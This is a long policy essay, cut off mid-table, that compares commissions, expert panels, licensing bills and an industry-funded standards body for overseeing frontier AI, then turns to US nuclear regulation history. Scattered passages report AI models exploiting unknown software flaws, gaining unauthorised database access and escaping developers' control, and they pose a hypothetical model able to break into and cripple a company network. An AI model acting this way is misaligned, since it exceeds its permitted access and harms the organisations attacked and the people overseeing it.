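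The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked hard to keep its advice from being ignored. Congress can adopt security proposals through the defence act it passes each year, and waiting for the final report would have meant missing a year's budget and defence act. The commission therefore published its *First Quarter Recommendations* in 2020 and planned to issue more each quarter. The final report's *Appendices and Blueprints* included draft legislation, so that members of Congress did not have to draft the legal language themselves. According to Defense Daily, the commissioners planned to spend six months after the report pressing the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to act on it.

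The commission had some success. The defence act that became law in January 2021 set up a task force to plan a national computing resource for AI researchers, an idea the commission had backed. A year later, Congress required reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations for the Defense Department, including the activities carried out in response and the funding for each (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*). This is much weaker than requiring the department to follow the recommendations. The newsletter article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) credited the commission with recommendations in over 190 laws that year, but Congress passed fewer than 100 laws in 2021, so the figure must count something other than laws.

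The commission also had an easier job than a panel on frontier regulation would have. In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, its executive director described the mission as maintaining the American advantage in AI. That largely meant asking the government to spend money and adopt the technology faster. Few companies had reason to fight such advice, and some stood to gain from it. The commission's success is weak evidence of what would happen to a panel that recommended stopping a company from releasing its best product.

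California offers a closer comparison. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI: Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, on September 29. According to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), the law builds on the group's recommendations.

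The working group had recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of serious incidents and independent assessment of risks. SB 53 follows much of this advice. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must tell the state within 15 days, or notify the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds that later appeared in the FRONTIER Act, so California's work may have influenced Congress as well.

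But SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed. It creates no Board of Frontier Models and does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. After the experts had reported, legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the main duties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will advise the legislature on that once a year.

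The working group probably helped produce a law the governor could sign, but it did not replace the political bargaining, which continued after the group finished its work. The group also deliberately avoided arguing for or against any particular legislation, so one cannot conclude that its members rejected a release gate.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 a year after it became law. By then, New York and Illinois had adopted similar frameworks, but AI models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. Singer and colleagues, who included Cuéllar, called the law a critical first step meant to generate evidence for later policy, so California's year of study had in effect led to a law that requires further study.

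A study commission can lead to a licensing agency. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the new technology. Her committee reported in 1984 and recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Parliament took until 1990 to pass the law. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began issuing licences the following year.

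| Study commission | Reported | Law passed | Gap | What the law did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | July 2004 | December 2004 | 5 months | Reorganised the intelligence agencies |
| National Security Commission on AI | March 2021 | December 2021 | 10 months | Required reports on its defence recommendations |
| California working group | June 2025 | September 2025 | 3 months | Required AI developers to disclose risks and incidents |
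| Warnock Committee | July 1984 | November 1990 | 6 years | Created a licensing authority |

These commissions are in the table because some law followed their reports, so they cannot show how often commissions succeed. Lieu's commission was never created. The only commission that led to a licensing authority, though, also had by far the longest wait for legislation. That may be because embryo research raised moral questions that the other subjects did not. In 1985 a bill to ban such research won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons and failed only because it ran out of time. But a power to refuse permission also creates opponents that a duty to publish does not, and a commission on frontier AI would face the same difficulty if it recommended licences.

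### Panels that stay in place

A standing panel of experts can respond to models that appear after a study commission would have closed. The European Union now has such a panel. On June 1, 2026, its executive, the European Commission, appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel on general-purpose AI, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms and advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

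The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk, meaning an EU-wide danger. The AI Act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. An alert can flag a smaller model that falls below this threshold. This is a sensible remedy for fixed thresholds, because the experts can react to what a model does without waiting for legislators to revise them.

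An alert allows the Commission to act but does not oblige it to. The Commission can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, and ultimately restrict it or order its withdrawal from the market. The panel can do none of these things. It can ask for information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, but under the Act the Commission decides whether to put the request to the developer. An alert also does not delay a release while officials consider it. Even so, a formal warning from the Commission's own experts would be awkward to ignore, especially if the danger later proved real. The panel resembles the American committee on reactor safeguards, which also advises a body with real power.

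The panel can also meet at short notice to discuss an emergency between regular meetings. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. That was about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the second regular meeting, on November 23, was the first that members could attend in person. However, a part-time panel of 60 people is not set up to supervise a training run from day to day.

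The United Nations has a panel with a wider reach and much less power, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts and first met in March 2026. It produces annual reports on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, along with shorter briefs on new developments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. This is faster than the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years for each cycle of reports, but it leaves less time for review. The briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

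Governments wanted the UN panel to be independent of themselves, the technology industry and the UN's own competing agencies. They could not agree on detailed rules for it, so they adopted a vague founding resolution. The panel's job is to bring together existing research. It has no right to inspect unreleased models, and there is no global regulator for it to alert. It can at most give governments a shared account of the evidence, which may help them negotiate, but it cannot compel a developer or a government to act.

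On October 13, 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and the reporting of incidents involving AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. The body would keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually make it public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists also wanted developers to cut frontier models off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

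Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens human existence. Even if he is right, that does not count against containment standards, which are meant to prevent engineering failures. Enforcement is the harder problem. The signatories said that voluntary commitments were not enough, yet standards from an international body would also be voluntary until governments wrote them into law.

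### Whether a commission replaces action

Critics of commissions suspect that legislators create them to avoid making a decision. While Lieu was calling for study in 2023, his fellow Democrat Ritchie Torres was among the lawmakers who wanted concrete rules immediately. Delay suits developers that don't want rules, and until a commission reports, hesitant members of Congress have a respectable reason to vote against every other AI bill. To prevent this, Lieu's bill stated that Congress could still pass AI laws in the meantime, but Congress could have done so anyway, and the statement would not have stopped anyone from using the commission as an excuse.

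The record since 2023 only partly supports the critics. Schumer's forums used up time without producing a comprehensive law. But Congress never created Lieu's commission and did not create a licensing agency either, so lawmakers can evidently put off a decision without a commission.

Supporters can also reply that a commission could design the agency. Lieu's bill asked its commissioners to consider new oversight bodies, which was part of its appeal. The campaign group Public Citizen and the AI researcher Gary Marcus both mentioned a possible new agency when they endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Britain's licensing authority began this way, as a recommendation from the Warnock Committee, a temporary panel. A commission on frontier AI could work out which risks justify refusing a licence, whom the law should cover and how a developer could appeal, and then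 give Congress a draft bill.

A commission of experts could not supply the safety tests that licensing needs. There are no agreed requirements for a safe model, mainly because the science is immature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described methods of evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025. A year of hearings would show legislators where the gaps are, but only research could fill them. A commission that promised a complete safety standard by a fixed date would either miss the date or produce an unreliable standard.

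A study commission is much easier to defend if Congress imposes some binding duties on developers when it creates one, because voluntary arrangements may not restrain them in the meantime. In Britain, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, before Parliament had acted on the Warnock report. It oversaw clinics and laboratories until the statutory authority took over. American AI companies also have a voluntary arrangement, the White House accord of September 2026. But fertility doctors had professional bodies that could damage a colleague's career, while frontier developers have no equivalent and are competing for far more money. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists suggested much the same division of labour when he endorsed Lieu's bill in 2023, saying that Congress needed to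 act on AI at once while the commission worked on strategies for the next decade.

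## Proposals that combine the two: boards, licensed evaluators and industry-funded bodies

Few politicians in Washington proposed a pure version of either design in 2026. On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track a bill that would make developers of advanced AI install an emergency "kill switch". Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and offered something close to a pure commission: a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy refused because another study could mean further delay. His bill was not a licensing scheme, since it let the company decide when to use the switch.

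The more detailed proposals pair experts who judge AI models with officials who can act on that judgement. They differ mostly in how much power the officials have and in whether anyone in government learns about a dangerous model before it is released to the public.

### A commission with emergency powers

Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission would both study AI and govern it, so Congress would not have to choose between the two. Its members would investigate companies, demand regular reports from them, write binding rules and impose fines. But they might first act as a study commission and report on AI's risks within 90 days of the body's creation, perhaps in classified and public versions.

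Sunstein wants the commission because of present risks and growing public concern. He also sees a good argument for making it independent, to reduce political pressure. Since Congress probably can't protect the commissioners from dismissal, he suggests that the president publicly promise not to remove them without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

The commission's most important power would probably be to issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". American agencies can already skip the usual comment period for a rule when they have good cause, but Sunstein would prefer explicit authority for AI. The power would be broad, because the commission could act against a disaster that was still some way off, or against an immediate threat that fell short of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act requires a threat to be both imminent and catastrophic.

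He calls his sixteen points preliminary, and he has not settled whether AI companies should pay for the commission or whether to include licensing. Without licensing, the commission would have strong powers to react but no automatic checkpoint before a release.

### Warner's board and the spy agency

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would divide oversight between a board that defines danger and an intelligence agency that looks for it. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill on July 21, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026).

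The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The heads of NIST, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add experts from outside government, including some who work for AI developers and some with no ties to them. Members would need a security clearance and could not vote on any matter from which they or their employers stood to benefit directly.

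The board would work out how to identify the capabilities that make a model a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This matters because the bill defines a frontier model as any model that is, or could be modified to become, very good at dangerous tasks, and sets no computing threshold. The definition avoids relying on a number that goes out of date, but a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until the board had finished its work.

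The board would have no say over any particular model. At least 21 days before a commercial release, the developer would have to give an AI security centre at the NSA access to the model, including its weights. The NSA would also run a secure test bed where companies that operate critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could test the model against their own systems before its public release. The agency would then share security advice, which the developer could ignore. A developer that withheld access would be fined at least $100,000 a day, but only after being given seven days to withdraw the model and provide access.

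By September Warner had a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It replaced the Risk Board with an AI Safety Board and would have given the government access 45 days before release instead of 21. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection blocked only this faster procedure, so the bill could still have gone through committee, but the Senate was about to leave until after the November elections.

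Warner mainly argued that Congress should act before a disaster. In The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called talk of human extinction "over the top" but worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were backing a rival bill, which Warner thought well intentioned but too concerned with reporting incidents after they happened. The objection therefore came from a senator who favoured some federal action on AI. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan compromise had stalled by the day of the objection.

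Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced a narrower bill, the SAFE AI Act, in July. It would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, and it would bar federal agencies from buying any system capable of generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban would deny a company government contracts but would not stop it from releasing a model. Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have used the same short name for the outline of a separate proposal.

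### The FRONTIER Act: licences for the evaluators

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The duties in the House of Representatives text grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on it by the time of release. If the company has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, it must register, publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that it followed the plan. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must hire a licensed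 evaluator to judge whether the plan is good enough. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI but had little revenue would therefore not have to hire a licensed evaluator.

Panels of experts in particular catastrophic risks would advise the under secretary of commerce on granting and revoking the evaluators' licences. The Act thus combines licensing with expert advice, but applies both to the evaluators rather than directly to the models.

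The evaluator would work continuously and report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator would have to tell the government and the developer within seven days. Its work would cover models that a company uses only on its own premises, which the Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 largely left out.

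The Act would give evaluators a good reason to report problems. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had already identified the weakness and the developer had failed to make the changes it recommended. But victims of a disaster could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Developers would also choose their own evaluators, an arrangement with a mixed record in other industries.

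Under the FRONTIER Act, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is more realistic than demanding proof of safety, but it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. It is also hard for an evaluator to apply, because the Act gives no method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic.

Supporters of private evaluators hope they can recruit experts whom the government can't afford. But some groups that want strong oversight doubt that Congress should rely on private evaluators from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the private market for evaluations does not yet exist. It proposes that the government do the checking first and, if a healthy market develops, gradually hand it over to firms the government has approved. The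 Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to another plan for private assessors, suggesting that government assessors could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers to check.

The Act's timetable adds to these doubts. The largest developers would not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the first licence was issued. Even if that happened as soon as the 180-day period for writing the rules ended, the requirement might not take effect for about 18 months.

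The bill also does little to establish or fund the under secretary's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office rests on a single line in the bill's definitions. The bill provides no budget for the office, and large developers would pay only enough in fees to cover the cost of registering them. The under secretary would have a lot to do and would depend on whatever money and staff Congress provided separately.

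### Who can stop a model, and when a judge comes in

The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The commerce secretary's emergency power covers the development, internal use or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding on the current facts. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

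Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. That would give developers some certainty. But if the commerce secretary was slow or unwilling to act, no other agency could restrict the model on those grounds.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could hear a challenge to a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary had issued a final one. A developer might therefore have to halt work for more than a month before a judge looked at the reasons. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge before it could stop a model. That would better protect a company against a secretary who used the power to punish it for its politics. It would also be slower, and a judge with no technical staff would have to assess evidence about a model that few people outside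 the company had seen.

### The price in state law

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from setting new requirements for AI developers on openness about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan listed California's SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois among the clause's targets. Congress would have replaced SB 53, the only American law that grew out of an expert commission on frontier AI.

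Some supporters of federal oversight thought this concession was too great. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the earlier discussion draft to be the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

On November 19 Trahan published a new summary of the bill that replaced the ban with a federal minimum, so states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Weaker state laws would be overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days after the summary came out that the full text had still not appeared.

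The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, so the federal rule is stricter. It could be harder to judge which law protects the public more when one covers more companies and the other demands more of each. The change also makes the bill less appealing to the industry, which wanted a single national standard and might still face several.

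### A standards body on the model of stockbroking

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan on July 14 for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. A firm generally has to join FINRA before it can sell securities to the public.

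Hassabis's body would be less strict at first, because companies could choose whether to take part. Those that did would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Once the process had been shown to work, taking part would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The body would then be close to a licensing agency funded by the companies that needed its licences.

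Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, based on the same model. An industry-funded body would appeal to an administration wary of regulation because it needs little public money, can pay salaries closer to those of AI companies and doesn't look like a new federal bureaucracy.

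Nguyen and colleagues wrote their analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen was once the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer to a real problem of coordination, and that choosing its form was never the hard part. They raise five unresolved questions:

- Can the body stay independent of the companies that fund it? FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but critics worry that the public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.
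- How should it handle secrets? A FINRA inspection has never produced a national security asset, but an evaluation of a frontier model could, and a body with early access to every such model would be a prime target for spies.
- Who will accept its findings as legitimate? Allied governments may not defer to an American body that industry pays for, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
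- Will it have access to the models and to people able to test them? Companies currently grant access one release at a time under confidentiality agreements, and most of the experts work in the private sector.
- Can anyone yet measure what it is supposed to measure? Models outgrow the tests, results carry uncertainty that testers don't report, and a certificate may describe a model that has since changed.

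They propose splitting the work. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would go towards defining what "safe" means, and organisations with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Funding agreements would last several years and guarantee access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or its models. The body would also certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one day would soon be out of date. This resembles licensing the company instead of the model.

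These suggestions are sensible, but they deal mainly with how to produce a trustworthy test result. They don't settle who would stop a release after a bad one. Hassabis's plan also leaves this question open, because a company can take part in testing without passing. The Senate's 2025 licensing bill left it open too.

### Private governance without a federal gate

Some proposals would give private bodies the main role and would not require developers to get federal approval. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, set out one that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise and oversee private organisations that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

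The case for this approach is that if nobody can write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, a single licensing agency is likely to write a bad one and then defend it for years. Several private bodies could try different standards and revise them quickly. No official could block a rival's model as a political favour, and a slow agency would not delay security fixes. Developers would join to avoid expensive lawsuits, and the government would need only enough expertise to supervise a handful of certifiers.

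The offer of legal protection is also the main weakness of Ball's design. The Institute for Security and Technology treated liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop of the plan it reviewed. Ball's design gives up part of that liability in return for good behaviour beforehand. The exchange is fair only if the certificates are demanding, and certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient.

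Developers that expect to do badly have the most reason to stay out. They could still be sued, but nobody could stop them from releasing a model. Joining presumably would not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over its attack on Hugging Face, since no customer caused it.

### The main designs side by side

The table uses the July texts of the two bills and treats the standards body as Hassabis proposed it.

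| | AI Regulatory Commission | Warner's July bill | FRONTIER Act | Frontier AI Standards Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commissioners | The board helps define dangerous capabilities; nobody rules on a release | The commerce secretary, after consulting the under secretary | The body itself |
| Who is on the body | Five members, including a chair | Members chosen by five federal officials, plus outside and industry experts | One official; expert panels advise on evaluators' licences | Undecided; at FINRA, public governors outnumber industry ones |
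| What it can block | Imminent or catastrophic threats; perhaps unlicensed models | Release without access for the NSA | Development, internal use or release that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Nothing at first; later, US release by companies that do not take part |
| Review period | None proposed | 21 days before release | None before release; evaluators report at least every six months | Up to 30 days before release |
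| Funding | Possibly AI companies | Government | Fees for registration; the largest developers hire their own evaluators | Industry, if it follows FINRA |
| Appeal | Courts | None against test findings; seven days to correct a violation | Hearing in the department, then federal court | Undecided; FINRA's decisions can go to the agency above it |

### One dangerous finding under five systems

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks. The model has not yet attacked anyone, but the developer's own testers discover that it can break into a well-defended company's network and shut the network down without human help.

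The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The term covers events such as theft of the weights, loss of control, actual harm and deception by the model, but not the mere ability to do damage, so discovering that ability would not oblige the developer to call the Commerce Department that day. The developer's licensed evaluator would be more likely to alert the department, because it could ask for the test records. If the evaluator concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend work on the model the same day, without warning if the danger left no time for one.

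The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary another 30 to rule. If both used all their time, the ruling would come on day 40, and the secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed on day 45.

The bigger difficulty is that she might not be able to issue an order at all, because she would first have to find a present or impending risk of harm on the Act's catastrophic scale. A model confined to a laboratory six weeks before release may not meet that test, and a model that could cripple a single company may not either. The evaluator must make an urgent referral only if the same test is met.

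Under Warner's July bill, the NSA would get the model 21 days before release, which is three weeks after the testers' discovery. Its staff would have a good chance of finding the same ability, and infrastructure companies could use the test bed to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. But nobody could stop the release because of what they found. Under Warner's September bill, which sets the period at 45 days, the government would get the model three days before the testers' discovery.

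Hassabis's standards body could see the model 30 days before release, which is 12 days after the discovery. While participation is voluntary, the company could decline to submit the model, or release it despite a bad result. The company would later have to take part, but it is unclear whether it could still sell a model that failed.

Sunstein's commission would learn of the danger from the company's next periodic report, unless its rules required faster notice. The commissioners could then issue an emergency order. Unlike the commerce secretary, they could respond to a catastrophic threat before it became imminent. Sunstein sets no deadline for them to act, so the timing would depend on how quickly they could meet and agree.

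A purely advisory commission without subpoena power, like the one in Lieu's 2023 bill, might never hear about the model. If an employee alerted the commissioners, the commissioners could warn the public or write to Congress, but the company could still release the model on schedule.

Warner's July bill gives officials early access to models but no power to restrict a release based on what they learn, while the FRONTIER Act lets an official stop a model but doesn't guarantee access to it beforehand. Congress could combine the two by requiring access 45 days before release and letting the secretary suspend a model based on the test results. The secretary would still need enough staff to test every model in time. The Institute for Security and Technology noted the same weakness in the plan it reviewed, which let developers release a model after a deadline even if government testers had not finished.

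### What passes to the next Congress

Any bill not enacted by early January 2027 lapses with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan will be in the House majority and Obernolte in the minority, which improves the chances of her floor for state laws. But President Trump could still veto any bill that passes, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him.

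The Democrats have not agreed on how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, which would consist of legislators, not outside experts. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on frontier model safety but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

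## What the nuclear record shows

No American company may build or run a nuclear power plant without government permission, so supporters of AI licensing cite nuclear power as a dangerous technology that a government has kept under control. Opponents cite it too, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978 and did not apply to build new ones until 2007. Nuclear power has also had most of the bodies now under discussion for AI: a regulatory commission that issues licences, a standing panel of experts, and a study commission that investigated the whole system of oversight after a serious accident.

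### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly over nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and told the AEC to keep making nuclear weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the present regulator, judge that these three jobs were incompatible within a single agency. The AEC put weapons and promotion first, and the public gradually lost confidence in how it handled safety.

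The government hurried to develop nuclear power because it feared the Soviet Union would do so first. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that if that happened, countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviets. Two years later another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC subsidised companies' reactors by offering research in its own laboratories and seven years' free use of government fuel, and then had to judge whether those reactors were safe.

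Nobody knew enough to write general standards, because engineers were still unsure how radiation affected the materials inside a reactor, or how to limit people's exposure after a large accident. The AEC's staff therefore judged each application separately, in two steps. A company first got a construction permit if it could give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk. It got an operating licence after it had built the plant and answered the remaining questions. This let construction start early, but by the second step the company had spent most of its money, which made refusing the licence much harder.

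The AEC also took outside advice. It set up a panel on reactor hazards in 1947 and merged it with another in 1953 to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*. The committee's part-time specialists reviewed each application independently of the staff before the commissioners decided. Its chairman, Rogers McCullough, told Congress in 1956 that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

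That year the AEC granted a construction permit for a fast breeder reactor despite the committee's reservations about its safety, and at first kept the committee's report from the public. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build the reactor, a new type that makes more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie near Detroit. Walker and Wellock treat the episode as early evidence that the AEC's wish to promote nuclear power could influence its safety decisions. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody outside the plant was harmed.

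Congress responded with *Public Law 85-256* (1957), which made the committee a permanent statutory body. It required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and publish its report, except for military secrets, and required the AEC to hold a public hearing. It also set aside public money to compensate victims of a nuclear accident, since private insurers would not cover the full risk.

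The committee still could not veto a reactor, but the AEC could no longer overrule it in private. This is probably the simplest way to strengthen an advisory panel, and Congress could easily copy it for AI by requiring any panel that advises on a model to publish its advice, without the dangerous details, before officials decide.

By 1974 the AEC's safety programmes had drawn such heavy criticism that supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed to split the agency. President Ford signed the law that October. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over responsibility for safety, while research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

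Several AI bills would again combine promotion and regulation in one agency. The Senate's 2025 licensing bill would have AI models tested by the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional work. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to stop a model to the commerce secretary, whose department exists largely to help American business. Conscientious officials may not be enough to keep the two jobs from conflicting, since many people at the AEC were conscientious too.

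### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

The NRC opened in January 1975 with much the same staff and rules as the AEC's regulatory side. On March 28, 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of one reactor's core. There was no major release of dangerous radiation, according to the NRC's *Our History*, but for several days people nearby had good reason to fear one.

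President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in about six months, the period Baird now proposes for a first report on AI. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. One of the NRC's own commissioners told the investigators that the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry, even though the 1974 split had changed its legal duties.

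The report also described a weakness in licensing itself. When a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. The same could easily happen with AI. If every frontier model can be tricked into ignoring its safeguards, an agency that judges models one at a time has little reason to refuse any one of them, and it could approve them all while the problem remained.

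The NRC's licensing examinations were also falsely reassuring. The operators at Three Mile Island had scored above the national average, according to Time's *Energy*, but the examinations put little emphasis on understanding how a reactor worked.

The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. One Kemeny member told Time that a group delays decisions while it looks for the lowest common denominator of agreement. Another, Governor Bruce Babbitt of Arizona, called the NRC a "headless agency" and compared it to a debating society. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a January 1980 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the commissioners had failed to take control and had mostly let their staff decide when the agency needed new policies. The report blamed this lack of leadership for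 slow, indecisive and cautious work.

The Kemeny Commission, a group of experts with no power to bind anyone, concluded that a group should not regulate nuclear power. This is consistent with its own role, because a panel can be good at working out what went wrong and bad at running an agency every day. The commission wanted to keep groups as advisers. It proposed an oversight committee of up to 15 people and stronger rights for the safeguards committee, including the right to take part in licensing hearings and to demand a formal reply from the agency. It also wanted the safeguards committee to stay part-time, because full-time federal employment might weaken its members' independence.

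In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, Carter (1979) said he agreed fully with the letter and spirit of the recommendations, but he rejected the main one. He kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners and gave their chairman more power.

| Kemeny Commission's proposal | What happened |
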